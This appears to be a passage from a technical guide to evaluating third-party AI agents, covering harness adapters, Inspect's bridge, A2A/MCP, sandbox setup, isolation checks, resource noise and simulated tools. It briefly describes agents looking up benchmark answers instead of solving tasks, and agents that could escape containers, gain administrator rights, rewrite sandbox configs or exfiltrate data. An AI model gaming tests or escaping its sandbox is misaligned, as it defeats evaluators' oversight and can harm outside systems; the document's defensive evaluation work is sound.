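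Harbor also supports agents that stay outside the container and send commands into it. Its own reference agent, Terminus-2, works this way, with a terminal session as its only tool. This keeps the agent's software from interfering with the task's, but it suits agents that do everything through a command line, because an agent with its own file editor would be editing files outside the container.

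Connecting an agent takes the least work when somebody has already written an adapter for another purpose. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is a standard that lets code editors work with coding agents, and its registry lists agents that support it. Harbor has one generic runner for every agent in that registry. An evaluator names the agent and a version, such as `acp:opencode@1.3.9`, and can tell the runner to allow or deny the agent's requests for permission. Builders connected their agents to ACP because they wanted users in those editors, so evaluators did not have to persuade them to support testing. Reusing a standard that builders already support seems a more promising route to a common interface than asking vendors to adopt one for evaluation, although ACP covers only agents that make sense inside a code editor.

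Harbor fits the refund agent less well. A basic Harbor task consists of one instruction, one container and one test script, with no customer for the agent to talk to. Harbor's registry contains customer-service tasks, and the software has settings for a simulated user, but its roadmap lists multi-turn conversation as unfinished. The larger obstacle is getting the shop to hand over its agent in a form that runs outside the company.

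### Redirecting the agent's model calls

Most agents send their model requests to an outside provider. An evaluator who can change where those requests go can place a relay in between, and doesn't have to touch the scaffold at all. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute, has a feature for this called the agent bridge. In a container, the bridge works as follows:

1. Inspect starts a relay next to the agent that accepts requests in the same format as a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.
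2. The evaluator changes the agent's setting for the model's address so that it points to the relay.
3. Whenever the scaffold calls the model, the relay records the request, forwards it to the model the evaluator has chosen, and returns the reply in the format the scaffold expects.
4. The scaffold runs any tool call itself. The result passes through the relay with the next request, because the scaffold sends it to the model as part of the history.

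For an agent written in Python, Inspect can also intercept the calls inside the program, without a separate relay.

The evaluator gets nearly all the text the model read and wrote, including the agent's own prompts, even if the vendor hasn't published them. The evaluator can also count tokens, impose a budget or try a different model in the same scaffold. For a closed agent that runs on the evaluator's machine, this is probably the best way to observe it from outside.

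A bridge doesn't deliver the task or give the agent an environment, so an evaluator has to combine it with another method, usually installation in a container. It doesn't work with the vendor's browsing agent, whose model calls never leave the vendor's servers. It also doesn't work with some installed agents, because they use a fixed address for the model or accept only the vendor's own login.

Translation between model formats causes subtler problems. The HAL team found one in LiteLLM, a library that does this kind of translation. LiteLLM checked for OpenAI's o-series names to decide whether a model accepted a reasoning setting, so GPT-5 could not use the setting until someone updated the library. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also describes how OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, could by default answer one call with a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next with the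 same model at 8-bit. An agent tested this way may perform worse than the one its customers use, and its replies would not show why.

Swapping the model also changes the agent being tested. Developers tune a scaffold's prompts to particular models, so a coding agent that does badly with an unfamiliar model may still be a good product. An evaluator who wants to judge the product should keep its original model and use the bridge only for recording.

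### Standard messages and standard tools

An evaluator would need no adapters for agents if every agent accepted tasks in one standard format and used tools through another. Two open standards come close to offering this. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later, one agent finds another, proves its identity and gives it a task over the web. The receiving agent can answer at once or open a longer task, during which it may pause to ask for more information. It doesn't have to expose its reasoning, memory or tools, a principle that *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, calls "opaque execution". In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server publishes a list of tools, and an agent that connects to it can read the list and call them.

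AgentBeats, a platform from a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses both standards for testing. Its developers turn the test itself into an agent, which they call a green agent. The agents under test are purple agents. ("Judge" and "subject" are easier to remember.) An assessment has four steps:

1. The judge receives a message with the web address of each subject and some settings, for example three tasks from the airline domain.
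2. It opens an A2A task and sends the subject its instructions.
3. The subject works and sends back messages or files. If the test provides tools, the subject connects to them, typically through MCP.
4. The judge scores the result and publishes it as structured data.

AgentBeats describes several ways for the judge to collect evidence. The subject can submit finished work, the judge can watch it act in an environment the judge controls, the test can consist only of conversation, or several subjects can play a game. This is more flexible than HAL's `run` function. For example, a simulated customer can reply as often as necessary.

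The argument for the design is that it reduces the number of adapters an agent needs. AgentBeats points out that a production agent facing ten benchmarks may need ten separate adaptations, and that each one makes the tested agent less like the product. *Position*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference that makes the same proposal, promises adoption "with minimal additional effort". That seems plausible for an agent that already has an A2A server. For any other agent, someone still has to write the server and, to enter the agent on the platform's leaderboards, package it as a container image, publish the image and supply keys for its model. A mistake in the server makes the tested agent differ from the product in all ten benchmarks instead of one.

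Tools are a harder problem. MCP lets a judge offer tools to an agent that accepts new ones. The shop's refund agent already has a refund tool, which calls the shop's own payment system. If the judge offers a second refund tool over MCP, the agent may have no way to load it. If the company adds a way to load it, the test no longer covers the tool that customers depend on. It would be better to keep the agent's own tool and connect it to a test payment system, but neither protocol helps with that.

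A judge may also see very little of what an agent does. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) compares the two protocols against seven requirements and finds that neither has built-in tracing. AgentBeats encourages the agents under test to report their progress as they work, but these reports are not independent records. The judge gets an independent record only of actions inside an environment that it controls.

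The platform requires every subject to start each assessment with a fresh state, which matters for a personal assistant with a lasting memory. If the subject runs in a container that the platform started, starting a new container resets most of that state. If it runs on a vendor's server and the judge has only an address, the evaluator has to trust the vendor to clear the memory and keep the same version throughout. The vendor may also refuse to publish a container image of a product it sells. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five modes of operation to accommodate such conflicts between openness, privacy and reproducibility. An evaluator still has to give something up, because other people can't exactly repeat a test that leaves the agent on the vendor's server.

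### A competition among agents built for the protocol

Liu and colleagues held a five-month open competition to see whether the design works beyond their own examples. It drew 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents from independent participants. If every judge could test every subject, building a separate adapter for each pair would take up to 139,166 adapters. The shared protocol requires 765, one per agent.

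The competition tested only some of those pairs. Participants built judges in the first phase. In the second, which began on 23 February 2026, they built subjects for a selection of the best judges to test, according to the organisers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). The third round of this phase had separate tracks whose judges were based on familiar benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 for coding agents and CyberGym for cybersecurity agents.

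This is strong evidence that very different tests can share one interface, since hundreds of people built tests that did, including a cybersecurity benchmark, the category HAL had postponed. It is much weaker evidence that unfamiliar agents can be connected to those tests, because every participant knew the protocol in advance, chose to enter and could adjust the agent until it worked. Participants who couldn't get an agent to connect are presumably not counted among the 467. Shi and colleagues' experiment with customer-service agents had the same limitation.

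The final round was somewhat closer to what an outside evaluator faces. It was for general-purpose agents, and Berkeley RDI asked for consistent performance across many judges and kinds of test. An agent that does well there can't be relying on an adapter for one benchmark, but its builder still designed it to enter the competition.

Liu and colleagues also did a case study with coding agents. They report that their method preserves "fidelity with the public record" and adds previously unpublished direct comparisons between agents. This is more relevant to agents built without the protocol, because the agreement suggests that putting an agent behind A2A doesn't change its score much. That is to be expected for coding agents, which take an instruction, work on files and finish. The result might not carry over to a refund agent that has to hold a conversation, or to a browsing agent whose vendor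 won't cooperate.

A more convincing study would have people write wrappers for existing commercial agents they didn't build. They would record the hours spent and the failures, and compare each agent's score through the wrapper with its score through its normal interface. Until someone does that, the competition mainly supports the claim that A2A works for builders who want to use it.

Like AgentBeats, UniACE and General AgentBench put different kinds of tasks behind one interface, but they avoid the problem of connecting an unfamiliar agent by supplying or constraining the agent side. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, because no model gains from a better scaffold, but a company can't use either one to test its finished refund agent. In the terms of the first section, they are generic across tasks, and to some extent across models, but not across agents.

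### Operating the agent as a person would

When a vendor offers only a user interface, the evaluator can test the agent through it. Someone creates an account, types in the task, waits until the agent appears to have finished and copies the reply. A script can do the same by controlling a web browser.

This method requires only permission to use the product in this way. It also tests exactly what customers get, including the confirmations, delays and warnings that other methods tend to switch off. For the vendor's browsing agent, it may be the only option.

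Running the tests by hand is slow, however. Eight trials of 50 tasks make 400 runs, which take one person about 67 hours at ten minutes each. A script can run overnight, but it stops when the vendor moves a button, asks for a new login or shows a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors). The script also has no sure way to detect when the agent is done. An agent that pauses for 40 seconds may be still working, waiting for an answer or stuck, and a script that ends the run too early wrongly records a failure.

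An evaluator can replace the script with a second AI agent that reads the screen and decides what to click. The second agent handles a redesigned page better than a script does, but it may also cause a failed run, so the evaluator has to inspect the recording to find out which agent went wrong. A fixed script is easier to trust, at least when the interface is just a text box.

The evaluator also sees only what the product displays, and usually has little control over the agent's version or memory.

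### Which connection suits which agent

The four example agents call for different methods. The table assumes that the evaluator has permission to test but didn't build the agent.

| | Coding agent in a terminal | Hosted browsing agent | Company's refund agent | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function wrapper** | Works; the function starts the program | Only if the vendor offers a programming interface | Works if the company provides access; the conversation must run inside the function | Works if other programs can call it |
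| **Installation in a container** | Best fit | Not possible | Only if the company releases the software | Possible if it runs on the owner's computer |
| **Redirected model calls** | Works if the user can set the model's address | Not possible | The company would have to change the setting | Possible if it runs on the owner's computer and the address can be changed |
| **A2A and MCP** | Needs a wrapper, usually a simple one | Only if the vendor runs an A2A server | Good for the conversation; the tools remain a problem | Good for requests; its memory needs a reset |
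| **Human interface** | Possible, but slow | Often the only way | Through the shop's chat window, with real orders unless there is a test shop | Possible with a test account |

An evaluator would normally install a coding agent in a container and redirect its model calls, which together give a realistic run and a detailed record. No combination of methods does as much for the hosted browsing agent. If the vendor refuses to help, the evaluator can only use the agent's text box and observe what is visible from the websites it visits.

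Whether an evaluator can connect the refund agent or the personal assistant to a test depends mostly on how far their owners will cooperate. A shop that wants an honest evaluation can put its agent behind an A2A server in perhaps a few days, and a simulated customer can then ask it for refunds. But when the agent calls its refund tool, the request goes to the shop's live payment system unless the shop or the evaluator has put a substitute at that address.

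## How a disposable test environment is set up, isolated and removed

A substitute payment system needs somewhere to run and a database of invented customers. If the agent issues a refund in one trial, the database will contain that refund afterwards, but the next trial needs a database without it. It is usually easier to create an ephemeral environment for each trial and destroy it afterwards than to find and undo all the agent's changes by hand. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an enclosed space with limited access to the evaluator's machine and the internet.

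### From specification to destruction

Most evaluation harnesses follow much the same steps. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a good example because its documentation covers nearly all of them.

Setup starts with a written specification of the software, the processor and memory limits, and the network access. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* mostly uses Docker Compose files for this. Docker is a common program for running containers, and a Compose file describes one container or several that work together. Each container starts from an image, a stored copy of a set of files and programs. The publisher can update an image without changing its name, so an evaluator who wants the same image later has to identify it by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. Otherwise an unnoticed library update can change a score.

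Building or downloading images is slow, so Inspect does it once, before the first trial. It then creates a new sandbox for every trial, as UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes, so trials that run at the same time can't change each other's files. They can still conflict in other ways, such as when several sandboxes try to use port 3000 on one machine, an example from NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*. NVIDIA's evaluator avoids this by giving each container its own network address.

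Next, Inspect loads the starting data by copying the task's files into the sandbox and then running a setup script. For a refund test, the script could fill the shop's database with the same customers and orders each time.

The agent may also need credentials, such as a login for the substitute payment system. These should expire soon and work only inside the test, so that a leaked one does little damage. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations, keeps model keys out of the sandbox. A trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model with a short-lived token. This works when the scaffold also runs outside the sandbox. A third-party coding agent installed inside the sandbox has to call its model from there, so the evaluator must either give it a key with a spending limit or use a relay that keeps the key outside.

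If the evaluator writes no Compose file, Inspect generates one that switches off the sandbox's network. An evaluator's own file replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default, so someone who writes a file just to raise the memory limit can accidentally put the agent online. Even with the network off, a search tool that runs outside the sandbox can still reach the web. Web access can also affect scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents looked up a benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving its tasks. If a task needs some access, the evaluator can list the permitted hosts, although METR points out that data can still leave through one of them, for example as an upload to a package index.

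During the run, the harness has to tell the agent's failures apart from its own. A timeout can mean that a command took too long or that the sandbox stopped responding. Inspect records which happened, if the sandbox software can distinguish them, so that a grader doesn't have to count a broken sandbox as a wrong answer. Some sandboxes also retry a command after a timeout. If the command issues a refund and the first attempt worked, the retry could issue a second one. UK AISI advises turning off retries for commands like this.

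When the agent stops, the harness saves the final state and the grader checks it. The sandbox often has to keep running until that check is done. For example, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, NVIDIA runs the project's tests in the same container that the agent changed. Some results take time to appear. If the refund tool puts refunds in a queue that the payment system processes once a minute, a grader that checks after ten seconds may find nothing. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviews how benchmarks deal with such problems. One benchmark monitors processes, file changes and network connections, but its paper gives no general rule for settling pending actions before scoring.

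Finally, the harness deletes the containers and their networks. Inspect does this after each trial and again at the end, in case someone interrupted an earlier cleanup with Ctrl+C. HAL's harness automatically deletes its virtual machines so that forgotten ones don't keep adding charges. The evaluator should also revoke any temporary credentials that work outside the container, because deleting the container doesn't cancel them.

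### When one trial changes the next

Suppose the harness did not reset τ-bench's shop database between trials. In the first trial, the agent returns Mei's water bottle, and the order's status changes to "return requested". In the second trial, Mei asks for the same return. A careful agent looks up the order and tells her that the return is already under way. It fails because the grader requires the amounts $54.04 and $41.64 in its reply. A careless agent can pass by quoting both amounts without calling the return tool, because the database was already in the correct final state before the conversation began.

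τ-bench does reset its database between runs, according to a review cited by *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*. The same is true of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For some other benchmarks, the published sources don't say whether anyone checked that all the relevant state was restored.

Data left over from earlier trials can help an agent, as when Claude read the version history, or hurt it. If one trial fills the disk, every later trial on that machine may fail too. Anthropic notes that such trials are no longer independent. An evaluator learns little more from eight failures caused by one full disk than from a single failure, and measures such as pass^k become unreliable.

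However, a clean start isn't always realistic, because people often give a coding agent a project that another agent has already tried and failed to fix. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests this by letting one agent attempt a task. If that agent declares success but has failed, the test keeps the final state and gives a second agent the same request from there. It then compares the result with one from a clean start. For Terminal-Bench tasks, the state includes installed software, settings and running processes as well as files, so restoring the project folder alone would not give the second agent a clean start.

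### Containers, virtual machines and groups of containers

A container shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel might get out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, which adds another barrier between the agent and the host machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a lighter version, the microVM, which Docker uses to separate coding agents from a developer's computer.

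A test may also need several machines. An agent that handles refunds needs at least a database and a payment service, and each can run in its own container on a private network. Groups of containers make an environment more realistic, but they don't strengthen the barrier between the agent and the host.

| | One container | Several networked containers | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation from the host** | Shared kernel | Shared kernel; connections between containers need rules too | Separate kernel |
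| **Starting time** | Usually the shortest | Depends on the slowest service and its data | Usually longer, because an operating system has to start |
| **Realism** | Good for files and command-line work | Good for a company's connected systems | Good for a full desktop or work on the operating system itself |
| **Typical use** | Coding agent | Refund agent | Agent that operates desktop programs |

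The starting times are only typical, and the size of the image or the starting data can affect them more than the type of sandbox does. Phones are even slower. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, reports that a complete reset takes several minutes, so its system usually just returns to the home screen. Changes to files or the clipboard can therefore carry over.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) describes a harness that can run agents in three environments. A developer can run an agent locally, without a sandbox, for a quick trial. Docker containers provide light isolation and fixed software versions for medium-sized evaluations. For large ones, the harness rents virtual machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, some with graphics processors. All three environments have the same interface, so nobody has to rewrite the agent or the benchmark to move between them.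 This is convenient for the trusted, open-source scaffolds that HAL mostly tests. Running an unfamiliar agent locally is a poor choice, even for a quick trial, because the agent would have access to the evaluator's files.

UK AISI also offers three options, but chooses between them more by risk. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes Docker Compose as the easy way to start, Kubernetes (which manages containers across many machines) as suited to larger and more complex environments, and virtual machines run by Proxmox as the option for high-risk evaluations. UK AISI considers isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host and the network. For example, a virtual machine with open internet access protects the host well but does very little to protect outside systems.

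Containers need careful settings too. UK AISI warns against relying on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may obtain full administrator rights there. Shared folders are also a risk, because an agent that can write to a folder on the evaluator's machine might alter the Compose file and give later trials more privileges than intended. Inspect blocks writable shared folders unless the evaluator explicitly allows them.

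Stronger isolation can make a test less realistic. In one of Hawk's strict configurations, a proxy accepts each outgoing connection before it reaches the destination, so every port on a remote computer looks open to an agent that scans it. This might not affect a coding agent, but it would invalidate a test of network skills.

### Checking the isolation

In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let agents reach the systems of real organisations. Evaluators therefore have to verify the isolation rather than assume that a setting does what its name suggests.

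The same setting can have different effects in different sandboxes. With Docker, an evaluator can connect one container in a group to the internet and keep another offline. In Hawk's standard Kubernetes setup, giving one container internet access gives it to the whole group, except for containers with networking explicitly switched off. METR tells users to check the isolation with each sandbox provider before relying on it. A simple check is to try connections from inside the sandbox that should fail. Evaluators can run it before the agent starts and repeat it whenever the configuration changes.

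### Machine resources and the score

A clean, well-isolated environment can still distort the score if the machine has too little processing power or memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

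The discrepancy came from how each system enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. It gives figures for three of the settings:

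| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | None, by definition |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

On a benchmark with 89 tasks, 6 points is about five tasks. The drop in container crashes explains only part of the gain. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended amount, the error rate fell by 3.7 points but the score hardly moved, because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that amount, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points.

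The extra memory allowed agents to solve tasks in new ways. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which can use up a small container's memory before they write any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Tight limits favour the second approach and generous limits allow both, so the two settings test somewhat different things.

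The effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models but hasn't tested others rigorously. The study also provides little evidence about different scaffolds. An agent installed in the task's container uses the same pool of memory as the work it does there, so a large scaffold may reach the limit sooner than a small one.

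Chance alone can produce differences of a similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Running more trials reduces this error, but it doesn't help if one agent had more memory than the other, because that advantage is present in every trial.

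Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of resources and the limit separately, far enough apart to prevent pointless crashes but not so far that the score rises noticeably. It also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set processor, memory and time limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours. They now treat any change to the agent's resources as a reason to rerun all trials.

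An outside evaluator can copy these settings but can't easily reserve hardware for its tests, as a model provider can. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this formally.

User and folder names might affect what an agent does. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes a test of which cloud service coding agents choose by default. The test ran under the user name "azureuser", and the agent chose Microsoft's Azure, but he couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it. He also reports that agents took shortcuts with security in folders with names like "poc", short for proof of concept. The article gives no numbers for either effect, but a neutral folder name is easy to choose. Mastykarz also recommends publishing the operating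 system and software versions with every result, which would help an outsider work out why two scores differ.

### What destruction cannot reset

Deleting an environment removes only what was inside it. A vendor may store an agent's memory on its own servers, where it remains after the evaluator deletes every container. Outside accounts also keep their contents, so a booking that the browsing agent made on a real website stays there until someone cancels it. Emails are harder to undo, because nobody can reliably take one back after a stranger has read it. *Darwin Mobile Agent* mentions social media posts as another example of changes that resetting the phone can't undo.

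The outside world also changes without any action by the agent. A live website may sell out of a product or move a button between trials, and software that a task downloads can change too. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some of which had stopped working properly because external software changed after the benchmark's release. An evaluator can avoid much of this by storing copies of the pages and packages in the environment, but those copies gradually go out of date.

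Model updates are harder to avoid. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's name. Freezing the software versions in the container doesn't prevent this, because the model runs elsewhere. When an evaluator compares two agents, alternating their trials helps, because any change in the websites or services that both use then affects them about equally. An update to only one agent's model still spoils the comparison, but the evaluator can look for a sudden shift in that agent's scores.

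### A personal assistant from setup to removal

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a personal assistant can find an unpaid invoice in its owner's mailbox, ask the accountant about it and add a reminder to the calendar. If the assistant runs on the owner's computer and works with standard mail and calendar software, a trial could go like this:

1. The specification calls for four containers, which hold the assistant, a mail server, a calendar and a simulated accountant who answers email.
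2. The harness creates them and loads several thousand emails, including the invoice. It sets the clock to a fixed date, so that the invoice is equally overdue in every trial.
3. The assistant gets a password that works only for this mailbox and expires after two hours.
4. The network rules let it reach the mail server, the calendar and its model. The mail server accepts messages to any address but delivers them only inside the test, so a mistaken email to a stranger goes nowhere.
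5. The assistant works until it reports that it has finished. The harness waits for the outgoing mail queue to empty, then saves the mailbox, the calendar and the assistant's memory.
6. The grader looks for one email to the accountant with the right invoice number, one reminder on the right day and no other messages or changes.
7. The harness deletes all four containers and cancels the password.

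If the assistant keeps its memory in a folder in its own container, the last step also erases that folder, so the assistant starts the next trial with no memory of the invoice.

A hosted assistant makes this much harder. If it supports only Gmail or Outlook, the evaluator needs a real account, and any emails the assistant sends really go out. The evaluator can fill the address book with test addresses, but the assistant can still write to someone else. Restoring the mailbox doesn't clear the assistant's memory, so in the next trial it may skip the search and look faster and more reliable than it is for a new customer.

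One solution is to open a new account for each trial, but a large test would need hundreds of accounts, and the vendor may well block someone who opens that many. Another solution is to delete the memory through the product's settings and test whether this worked. For example, the evaluator could mention an unusual fact in one session, such as the name of an invented pet, and ask about it after the deletion. If the assistant still gives the name, the deletion failed, but a missing name doesn't prove that the memory is gone, because the assistant may just not have retrieved it. The evaluator could also compare later trials with first trials on new accounts, since a steady improvement would suggest that something carried over.

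Erasing the memory after every session would also make it impossible to test one of the main reasons to use a personal assistant. A customer expects it to remember next month which accountant to ask. One benchmark in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* resets single-session tasks and keeps state only within tasks that explicitly consist of several sessions. In such a task for the assistant, the owner might introduce the accountant in the first session and ask about the invoice in the third, with the reset only after that.

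## Building a separate environment for each agent

An evaluator can give every trial a clean start without designing a new environment for each agent. τ-bench loads a fresh copy of the same shop each time, and every agent has to work with the same 15 tools and the same policy. A per-agent environment is designed to fit the agent being tested. If a company's refund agent calls a tool named `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount in cents, the environment offers a tool with that name and those inputs, a database with orders to refund, and tasks that resemble the agent's actual job. The evaluator creates and destroys both kinds of environment in the same way.

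### An environment for the refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an outside evaluator test its refund agent but won't give access to its order and payment systems. The evaluator first lists the agent's tools, with the inputs each one accepts and the replies and errors it can return. Say there are six: find a customer, look up an order, read the returns policy, refund a card, issue store credit and pass the case to a person. Before writing any tasks, the evaluator should check whether an environment can be built, as *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) recommends. If the card refund needs a live confirmation from the shop's bank, for example, the evaluator should find that out before writing fifty tasks that depend on the refund.

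The evaluator then reproduces or imitates each tool and tests it. *CrossEnv* (2026) gives a sensible procedure. A tool that only reads should return the right information and leave the data unchanged. A tool that writes should make the intended change, and a later query should confirm it. The tester also tries invalid inputs and conflicting operations, such as refunding $5,000 on a $54.04 bottle or refunding the same bottle twice. *EnvScaler* (2026) automates a similar check with two language models. One calls the tools without seeing their code, and the other reads the code, the tool's reply and the change in the data, and judges whether they are consistent. These checks can show that a tool works consistently, but not that it works like the shop's own tool. *ToolSpace* (2026) points out that invented tools need not match any real interface.

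The data has to be consistent too. A refund can't exceed the payment, and a customer who complains about a kettle must have bought one. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) imitates workplace and social apps such as Slack and Lark. It arranges each user's records as a tree (a user has calendars, a calendar has events), gives every record an identifier and links related records by identifier instead of copying them. A shop's tree would run from customer to order to item and payment. *MCP-Persona* fills some fields from fixed lists or at random, has a model write others, and takes some text from real public posts with the personal details masked. An evaluator could use a shop's old complaints in the same way, if the shop will share them.

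The tasks determine which records the database must contain, so it helps to write them before filling it. In *SpecOps* (2026), which tests finished agents automatically, a model wrote a task that told the agent to answer David's email with the Q3 projections, but the environment contained no Q3 projections. A second model, assigned to review the tasks, caught the mistake.

The tasks come from the agent's stated purpose. If the shop wants the agent to settle returns within policy and pass everything else to staff, the test needs some valid returns, some late ones to refuse and some cases that belong with a person. Old support tickets are the best source for the wording of customers' requests. Without them, the evaluator can copy a step from *MCP-Persona*, which removes details that a real user would leave out. The customer then asks about "the kettle I bought last month", and the agent has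 to find the order number. Someone must check that the agent can still find the missing detail with its tools.

Each task also needs a grader, which for the refund agent mostly checks the final database. Letting a model write the grader is risky. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, without specific guidance, models produced twelve or more metrics per agent and favoured measurements such as response time over task success. The models also planned thoughtful criteria but implemented them by counting keywords. The study's own system does better by working from the agent's source code, which an outsider often doesn't have.

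### Checking that a task can be solved

A task can fail every agent because it is impossible, or pass every agent because its grader checks too little. *FACET* (2026), which generates tasks for the command line, accepts a task only if it meets four conditions:

$$\text{accept} = B \,\wedge\, \neg V(e_0) \,\wedge\, (e_T \neq \bot) \,\wedge\, V(e_T).$$

Here $B$ means that the environment builds, $V$ is the grader's verdict, $e_0$ is the starting state, and $e_T$ is the state after a reference solution has run (⊥ if it crashed). So the grader must fail the starting state and pass the state that a correct solution produces.

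This rule would have caught the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but it would also exclude some tasks that a refund test needs. When the right decision is to refuse a late return, the database is already correct at the start. The evaluator can keep such a task by having the grader also check the reply, for instance for the date the return window closed, so that an agent that does nothing fails.

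The reference solution should use the same tools as the agent. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) has a model write a solver that can read the entire database, including identifiers that the agent has to discover. Such a solver could refund order 4417 even if the agent has no way to learn that number from what the customer tells it. Repeating the check is also worthwhile. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs the relevant tests five times in each environment and discards environments that give inconsistent results.

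After the trials, the evaluator destroys the environment but keeps its specification, which includes the imitated tools, the starting data, the tasks and the graders. If the shop later lets the agent handle exchanges, the evaluator adds one tool and a few tasks, and can rerun the old tasks to see whether anything got worse.

### Three ways to supply the tools

The most faithful tool is the real software. The shop might let the evaluator run a copy of its order system in a container, connected to the payment provider's test mode. The copy would include any undocumented quirks. *AutoGym* (2026) credits carefully hand-built environments, such as WebArena's self-hosted websites, with setting the standard for realism, but notes that they are expensive to extend and that their tasks are fixed once written. For a third-party agent, the bigger problem is usually getting permission to run the software.

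Or someone can write an imitation, a small program that accepts the same calls and keeps its own database. τ-bench's shop works this way. How closely an imitation matches the original depends on what its author knew about the original, and *MCP-Persona* has evidence on this. The team opened test accounts on the real apps and recorded how each tool responded to valid inputs and then to deliberately faulty ones. A language model wrote Python imitations from these recordings. For comparison, the team also made imitations from the documentation alone.

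They tested both versions on 50 recorded calls to 14 tools in Lark and gave each imitation the same starting data as the real tool. The imitations built from recordings matched the real tools on whether a call should succeed in 94% of cases, against 58%, little better than chance, for those built from documentation. The imitations built from documentation rejected 13 of the 25 calls that the real tools had accepted, often because of rules the model had made up.

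This is a strong argument for recording real calls, and a shop could provide a few hundred from its logs without giving anyone access to its systems. But 50 calls to one app is a small test, and the 94% covers only whether a call succeeded or failed. The team measured separately how similar the wording of the replies was, and did not report whether the stored data matched afterwards.

In the third approach, a language model replaces the program behind the tool. It reads the agent's call and writes a plausible reply. ToolEmu used this method in 2023 to look for dangerous behaviour in agents without building the tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) does something similar for any MCP server, using only the server's documentation. An evaluator can set this up quickly, even for a tool with no public copy.

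| | Real software | Imitation in code | Model that plays the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the evaluator needs** | A copy and permission to run it | Documentation and, preferably, recorded calls | A description of the tool |
| **Typical fault** | Slow to set up and reset | Lacks rules that nobody recorded | Loses track of the data or invents rules |
| **Same reply to the same call** | Usually | Yes, if the code is deterministic | Not reliably |
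| **Use for the refund agent** | Best, if the shop has a staging copy | The likely choice otherwise | Trying out ideas before building anything |

### What happens when a model plays the tool

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. For each of 400 tool calls from 167 environments, the researchers gave a model the current data, the call and the tool's source code. The model had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The researchers then compared its prediction with the result of running the code.

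All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly left the data alone 99 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing. When the call did change something, they got the resulting data right in only 10 to 23% of cases, or 19 to 25% with reasoning switched on. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of changes rose. In a larger set with 100 calls at each level, the models were right 53 to 81% of the time for one change, 22 to 39% for two and 1 to 6% for five. A refund can easily make four or five changes, for example to the order status, the payment record, the stock count and the customer's history.

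Some of these failures are harmless, because the benchmark requires an exact match and no model can predict the exact time a program will record for a refund. The figures don't show how much of the drop comes from such failures. Other errors clearly matter. In one test, four models refused to record three valid wildlife sightings, and three of these models objected to normal latitudes such as 38.75. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that a task was already complete, although the data in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

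The most troublesome errors go unnoticed. Four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64% of the cases where a call made three or more changes and the model got the data wrong. A simulated payment tool could therefore confirm a refund but leave the order marked as unpaid. The agent would have no reason to suspect a problem, and a grader that checks the order would count the error against the agent.

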